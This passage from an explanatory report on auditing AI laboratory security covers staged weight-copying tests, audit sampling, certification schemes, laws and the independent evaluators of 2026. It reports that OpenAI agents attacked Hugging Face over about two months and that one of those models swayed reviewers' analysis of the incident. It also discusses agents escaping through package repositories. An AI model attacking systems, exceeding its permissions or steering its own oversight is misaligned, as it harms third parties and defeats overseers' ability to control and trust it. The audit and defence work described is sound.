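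The laboratory reviews all open exceptions together once a week, because exceptions that each looked reasonable to the person who approved them can combine to give a model a route between projects. For example, one project may have permission to keep an old login service for a few days while another has permission to keep a connection to that service.

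## Auditing the environments

An audit compares the protections a laboratory claims to have with the ones that exist. The invented laboratory's staff already run routine checks, but they report to managers who want projects to continue, and they may overlook the same weakness every month. The laboratory therefore brings in outside auditors, who work in five steps:

1. Fix the scope.
2. Check that projects are in the right tiers.
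3. Test each tier's security controls.
4. Report the exceptions.
5. Verify the repairs.

Auditors check the environments once a year, the minimum in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), an industry guide for companies that train models. The guide also calls for an assessment after significant changes, which at this laboratory would include a new cluster or a model with a dangerous new capability.

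### Scope and ratings

An audit's scope is a written list of the sites, networks, projects and outside companies to check, the period to cover and the claims to test. A company can get a good result by leaving its weakest system off the list. All four cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened in environments run by a contractor, so an audit of only Anthropic's own clusters would have missed them.

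Auditors can look for gaps in the list by comparing it with other departments' records. If the laboratory has bought 10,000 chips and the listed clusters contain 9,400, staff have to show the auditors the other 600. Bills from cloud providers reveal rented machines missing from the list, and contracts with outside evaluators show who else may hold a copy of a model.

To check the ratings, the auditors start from the job scheduler's records, because a project that nobody rated won't appear in the ratings file. They pick some projects and rate them again without seeing the original ratings. Most of the sample should come from the lower tiers, where a mistake leaves a dangerous project underprotected. The auditors also compare each project's description with what its jobs did. If a Tier 1 project has started downloading hacking tools, its rating is probably out of date.

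Auditors check the project's sensitivity rating before running the security tests because a wrong rating makes the test results misleading. For example, an environment could pass every Tier 2 test while holding a model that belongs in Tier 4.

### Examine, interview and test

NIST's Special Publication 800-53A describes three methods for assessing the controls in the agency's security catalogue. Assessors examine a control by reading documents, inspecting settings or watching people work. They interview the people who run or use it, and they test it by operating it under set conditions and comparing the actual results with the expected ones.

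Auditors find different faults with different methods. They read policies to learn what managers intended and check settings to learn what the machines will enforce. Interviews are good for finding shortcuts, such as a shared password that staff use when the approval system is slow. Tests can expose faults that nobody knows about.

NIST breaks each control into separate statements, and the assessor marks each one "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The assessor also decides how closely to look and how many items to cover. For Tier 1, reading the access policy and checking a few accounts may be enough. For Tier 4, the hypothetical laboratory wants all three methods applied to every route to the weights.

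The same procedures work for part of the SL5 draft, because Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST's catalogue. The overlay sets out only what SL5 adds or changes. Auditors would have to write their own tests for the additions, such as the hardware limit on traffic leaving a weight enclave.

### Can one person copy the weights?

Suppose the laboratory claims that no one person can copy the flagship's weights out of Tier 4. The auditors first make the claim precise. It covers administrators and custodians as well as researchers, and it covers backups and compressed versions as well as the main file. Two accounts that belong to the same employee count as one person. The auditors then list the ways that one person might succeed:

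| Route | Documents to read | Settings to inspect | People to question | Copying attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve one's own request | Access policy and past approvals | Whether the system recognises two accounts as one person | Approvers: when did you last refuse a request? | An engineer requests access and approves it from a second account |
| Switch off the approval rule | Records of changes to the approval software | Who can edit the rule | Administrators: who can make an urgent change at night? | One administrator tries to remove the second approver |
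| Restore a backup | Backup schedule and register of copies | Who can start a restoration | Storage engineers: how would you recover a lost checkpoint tonight? | One engineer restores a file to a machine she controls |
| Run a program that copies files | Code reviews and signing records | Who can use the signing key | Developers: how did your last urgent fix get in? | One developer submits a program with a hidden copying step |
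| Remove a drive | Entry logs and drive register | Locks, seals and camera coverage | Technicians: what happens if your escort is called away? | One technician tries to carry out a marked drive |

The attempts use a worthless decoy file, as in the routine exfiltration tests. The decoy needs the same storage, encryption and permissions as the real weights, or the auditors will learn little about how well the weights are protected. A few managers know when the attempts will happen, but the staff who watch for alarms don't, so the auditors can also see whether anybody notices.

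Suppose four attempts fail, but the storage engineer restores the decoy without a second approval because the backup software is older than the two-person rule and doesn't enforce it. The laboratory's claim is then false, even though most of its protections work. The main storage system enforces the rule, and every approver describes the procedure correctly. The auditors find the gap by asking the engineer how she would recover a lost checkpoint and then having her do it.

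If all five attempts had failed, the auditors still couldn't have said that copying was impossible. They could have reported only which routes they tried, with what skill and for how long. The claim also doesn't cover two employees who work together.

### How many access grants to check

The copying attempts show whether the rule holds today. To find out whether staff followed it all year, the auditors look at past grants of access. If the laboratory makes 100 temporary grants a week, it makes 5,200 a year, too many to investigate individually.

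The auditors can take a random sample instead. If 5% of grants break the rule, the chance that all *n* grants in the sample follow it is about 0.95ⁿ, which is 4.8% for 59 grants. A sample of 59 therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one grant that breaks the rule. If only 1% of grants break the rule, the auditors need a sample of about 299 for the same chance.

A clean sample of 59 grants can't rule out a failure rate near 5%, which would mean about 260 broken grants in the year. If only one of the year's 5,200 grants is fraudulent, the sample has about a 1% chance of including it.

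Software can check all 5,200 grants for anything on record, such as whether the requester and approver were different people and whether access ended on time. Sampling is for questions that need judgment, such as whether an engineer needed the checkpoints she asked for. The auditors should draw the sample themselves from the storage system's record of who opened the weights, because a list from the approval system would leave out anyone who had bypassed it.

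### Reporting exceptions and verifying repairs

If a departure from the rules is an authorised exception, the auditors check that the approval hasn't expired and that any substitute protection works. They report every other departure as a failure. In each finding, they record the rule, the evidence, what the failure exposed, who is responsible for the repair and the deadline.

Auditors need to share urgent findings before the report is finished. They tell the head of security about the backup gap the day they find it, and staff search the backup logs for signs that anyone has already used it.

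After the laboratory adds a second approver to the backup software, the same engineer tries again. The auditors also look for other old programs that don't enforce the rule. For broken access grants, they sample records from after the repair, since the earlier records will always contain the mistakes. The Cloud Security Alliance also calls for follow-up assessments and suggests keeping test results from before and after a repair.

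Reviewers can easily miss the last step, checking the repairs. METR and Redwood Research had not checked OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring when they published their summary in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An audit contract should include this follow-up check from the start, so that the company can't decide against it after reading the findings.

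### What a certificate establishes

A laboratory may already have certificates from general security schemes, and auditors can reuse some of that evidence. The table compares three established schemes with two documents written for AI.

| Scheme | Written for AI development? | What it produces | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | No | An accountant's opinion | The controls that a company described were suitable and, in a Type 2 report, worked over a period | Systems outside the description |
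| ISO 27001 | No | A certificate | The company has a working process for managing information security risks | Whether a particular control would survive an attack |
| FedRAMP High | No, for cloud services used by US agencies | A government authorisation | The service meets a demanding set of NIST controls | Systems outside the authorised service |
| AI Controls Matrix | Yes | No certificate by itself | A common list of controls for an assessor to use | Proof that anybody has applied them |
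| SL5 draft | Yes | No certificate | A detailed target for the most sensitive work | Many controls that SL5 would also need |

Each of the three established schemes covers only what is in the audit's scope. An AI company could have a clean SOC 2 report on its customer product even though the report's system description excludes its training cluster. The report can also leave out a supplier's controls, which matters when another company owns the building and the servers. A reader should therefore look at the system description before the auditor's opinion.

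These schemes were also designed before models could attack the systems they run on. An auditor might confirm that a company patches its servers promptly without asking whether an agent could escape through the package repository. The schemes don't check whether a project is in the right tier either.

The SL5 draft is closer to what a laboratory needs, but it's unfinished, and a company that met all its requirements could not yet claim SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say that most controls from existing high-security baselines are also necessary, and they plan to map FedRAMP High and a US defence standard to SL5 in later versions. The draft also has no measures specific to a model that acts against its developer, although such measures overlap with defences against states.

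The Frontier Model Forum recommends independent audits even when no rule requires them, and gives SOC 3, the public version of a SOC 2 report, as an example. Such an audit is reasonable for Tiers 1 and 2, which face threats similar to those at other technology companies. For Tier 4, the staged copying and escape attempts provide much better evidence than a general certificate.

### Audits and inspections under the law

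Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual independent audits from 2028. Their value will depend heavily on the standard the auditor applies. If that standard is only the developer's own framework, a developer that makes modest promises will be able to meet them easily, as it can under California's SB 53. The audit would still show whether the company had done what it said it would do.

California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of auditors. A registry can show who does this work and give people a place to look when they doubt an auditor's independence, but being listed doesn't prove that an auditor can assess a training cluster.

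The EU's powers are broader but less regular. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a provider of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code. Refusing can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to investigate a suspected problem, but the two articles don't set up yearly inspections of data halls.

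Lawsuits can also produce evidence by forcing a company to hand over internal records, but usually only after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### RAND's four models of oversight

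Researchers at RAND looked at how the United States enforces security in industries such as electricity, health care and nuclear power. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, used these cases to propose four ways of overseeing AI developers:

| Model | Who checks | Expected security | Expected compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
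| Mandatory government standards for high-risk developers | Government, with inspections and its own simulated attacks | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to supply federal agencies | An outside assessor, then the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An outside auditor, then an industry committee | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Mainly the company itself | Low | Low | Low |

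In the other industries, oversight has failed when rules were voluntary and when approvals were slow. The body that sets reliability rules for the North American electricity grid ran a voluntary scheme for years, and some companies didn't fully follow it. Congress made enforcement possible in 2005. Federal agencies wanted cloud services authorised through FedRAMP, but approvals took so long that some used uncertified ones.

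Other schemes had inadequate audits, unreliable tests or outdated guidance. The US health department's inspector general found in 2024 that audits under the health privacy law HIPAA were too narrow to assess how well companies protected electronic records. The number of investigators had fallen by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. A review of the chemical industry's security programme found that the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years.

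Mitch and colleagues had little public data on how secure the regulated companies were, so they couldn't say firmly which regimes worked best. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI laboratories. The ratings in the table are therefore informed judgments, and the specific failures are stronger evidence than the rankings.

The models could be combined by matching them to a laboratory's tiers. Mandatory inspection makes most sense for Tier 4, because much of the harm from a theft or an escape would fall on people outside the company. Industry certification would probably be enough for tuning a chat model that customers have used for a year. Matching the models to tiers would also reduce the number of inspections, which matters because several of the older regimes ran short of staff.

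### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so it amounts to self-regulation with outside assessment.

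The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a more specific pledge that month to admit "embedded evaluators", who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model. This is a strong argument for examining the development environment as well as the finished model.

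Anthropic has done more to carry out its pledge. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

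METR is the only evaluator with the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers therefore learn little from the label "independent evaluator" unless the company also states the evaluator's terms.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The assessors will receive some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including checkpoints and source code.

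OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI with "scoped rules of access". OpenAI can withhold information from the team for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and will choose which employees the team can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In return, Apollo Research can publicly explain what limited its work.

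Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that they have less than the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. That conclusion seems right. Letting the company choose the interviewees is an especially serious restriction on an audit, because the employee who knows about a shortcut is often someone a manager wouldn't think to send.

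These assignments will teach the evaluators a lot about how models behave and how companies monitor them, but as publicly described, none focuses on whether somebody could steal the weights. Even if the evaluators happen to notice a weak lock or a forgotten administrator account, a laboratory still needs a separate security audit to look for such weaknesses.

### What independent reviewers could see in 2026

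The access given to outside reviewers has varied in recent reviews. In the autumn, companies gave reviewers more material but kept considerable control over what the public could read.

| Review | Published | What reviewers saw | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 26 August | One week of the agents' activity, during six days on site | OpenAI set the terms |
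| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | 20 October | Only the internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| OpenAI's monitoring system | 22 October | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Public summary only; reviewers couldn't disclose redactions |
| Section on automated research in the same Anthropic report | 5 November | The private risk report, internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

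Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could follow how the agents communicated and reasoned during the attack. But according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI limited them to one week of an episode that lasted about two months. OpenAI's own technical report covered the full period in less depth, so outsiders depend mainly on the company's account for the other weeks.

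The reviewers also couldn't read all the material themselves. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found its work unreliable, and METR's chief scientist said the agents' own reasoning often swayed the AI analysis. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have detected one.

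This makes claims that something didn't happen much weaker, because they depend on the model having noticed everything important. The findings still have value, since a person can check a quoted message against the original log. Future reviewers could give the same records to models from different developers and read a random sample themselves. They would also need more time on site.

For serious incidents, METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigation or review it in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks these researchers should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. That access would let them test whether a model would repeat the behaviour and whether its training had caused it. An environment auditor would also need the network settings and access records from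 the time of the incident, before engineers repaired or wiped the machines.

Anthropic said at the end of August that it planned to have METR independently review its incidents, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. METR's October and November reviews in the table cover different subjects, so they do not replace the planned review.

### Paying and finding auditors

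An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. More than 100 researchers signed a public letter on 18 September asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their minimum conditions: AI companies must not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings.

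On the same day, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting company Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic is paying for the work, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it may struggle to meet the letter's second condition if much of that deployment work involves Anthropic's products.

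METR takes no payment from AI companies and is funded by donations. But companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Critics have also questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These connections don't show that its conclusions are biased, and METR did publish a finding that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Still, a company has some power over an auditor, even one it doesn't pay, if it can withdraw access to its models.

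A pooled fund would help most if it also chose the auditors, because they could then report problems without losing a client. Each developer would pay a fixed annual fee, and the fund would assign auditors and replace them every few years.

A shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. If each audit needed a team the size of Apollo Research's for the same length of time, it would take 24 person-months. Auditing the twelve companies with published frameworks once a year would take 288 person-months, or 24 people working full time. That isn't many, but they would need to understand AI clusters, network attacks and physical security, and the laboratories want to hire the same people. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Some of that money could be used to train people for security audits, which require more than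 skill at testing models.

### Secret findings and the auditors' own access

A full audit report would show attackers how to break in, so a laboratory can't publish it while the flaws remain. Secrecy also hides embarrassing findings. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates of how much Anthropic's research had accelerated. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

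His reason is plausible, but readers can't judge it without seeing what he removed. METR's right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information helps to solve part of this problem. The invented laboratory goes further in its security audits. Its auditors publish the scope, the claims they tested, the number of serious findings and how many remain unfixed after the deadline. The board and a government security agency receive the full report, so someone outside management can compare the two versions.

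Giving auditors access is itself a security risk. AI companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. A foreign intelligence service might also find it easier to recruit one auditor than employees at several laboratories. During the summer review of its monitoring, OpenAI gave the researchers devices that never left the building and had staff accompany them.

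The invented laboratory applies its ordinary rules for outside evaluators to auditors, including escorts in Tier 4. Auditors get read-only access to settings and logs, and the decoy means they never need to open real weights. Their notes on Tier 4, including any written by AI tools that help them, stay inside Tier 4.

Escorts must not sit in on interviews, because an employee is unlikely to describe a forbidden shortcut in front of a colleague from security. The laboratory provides a private room with no access to its systems, and the auditors choose whom to invite.
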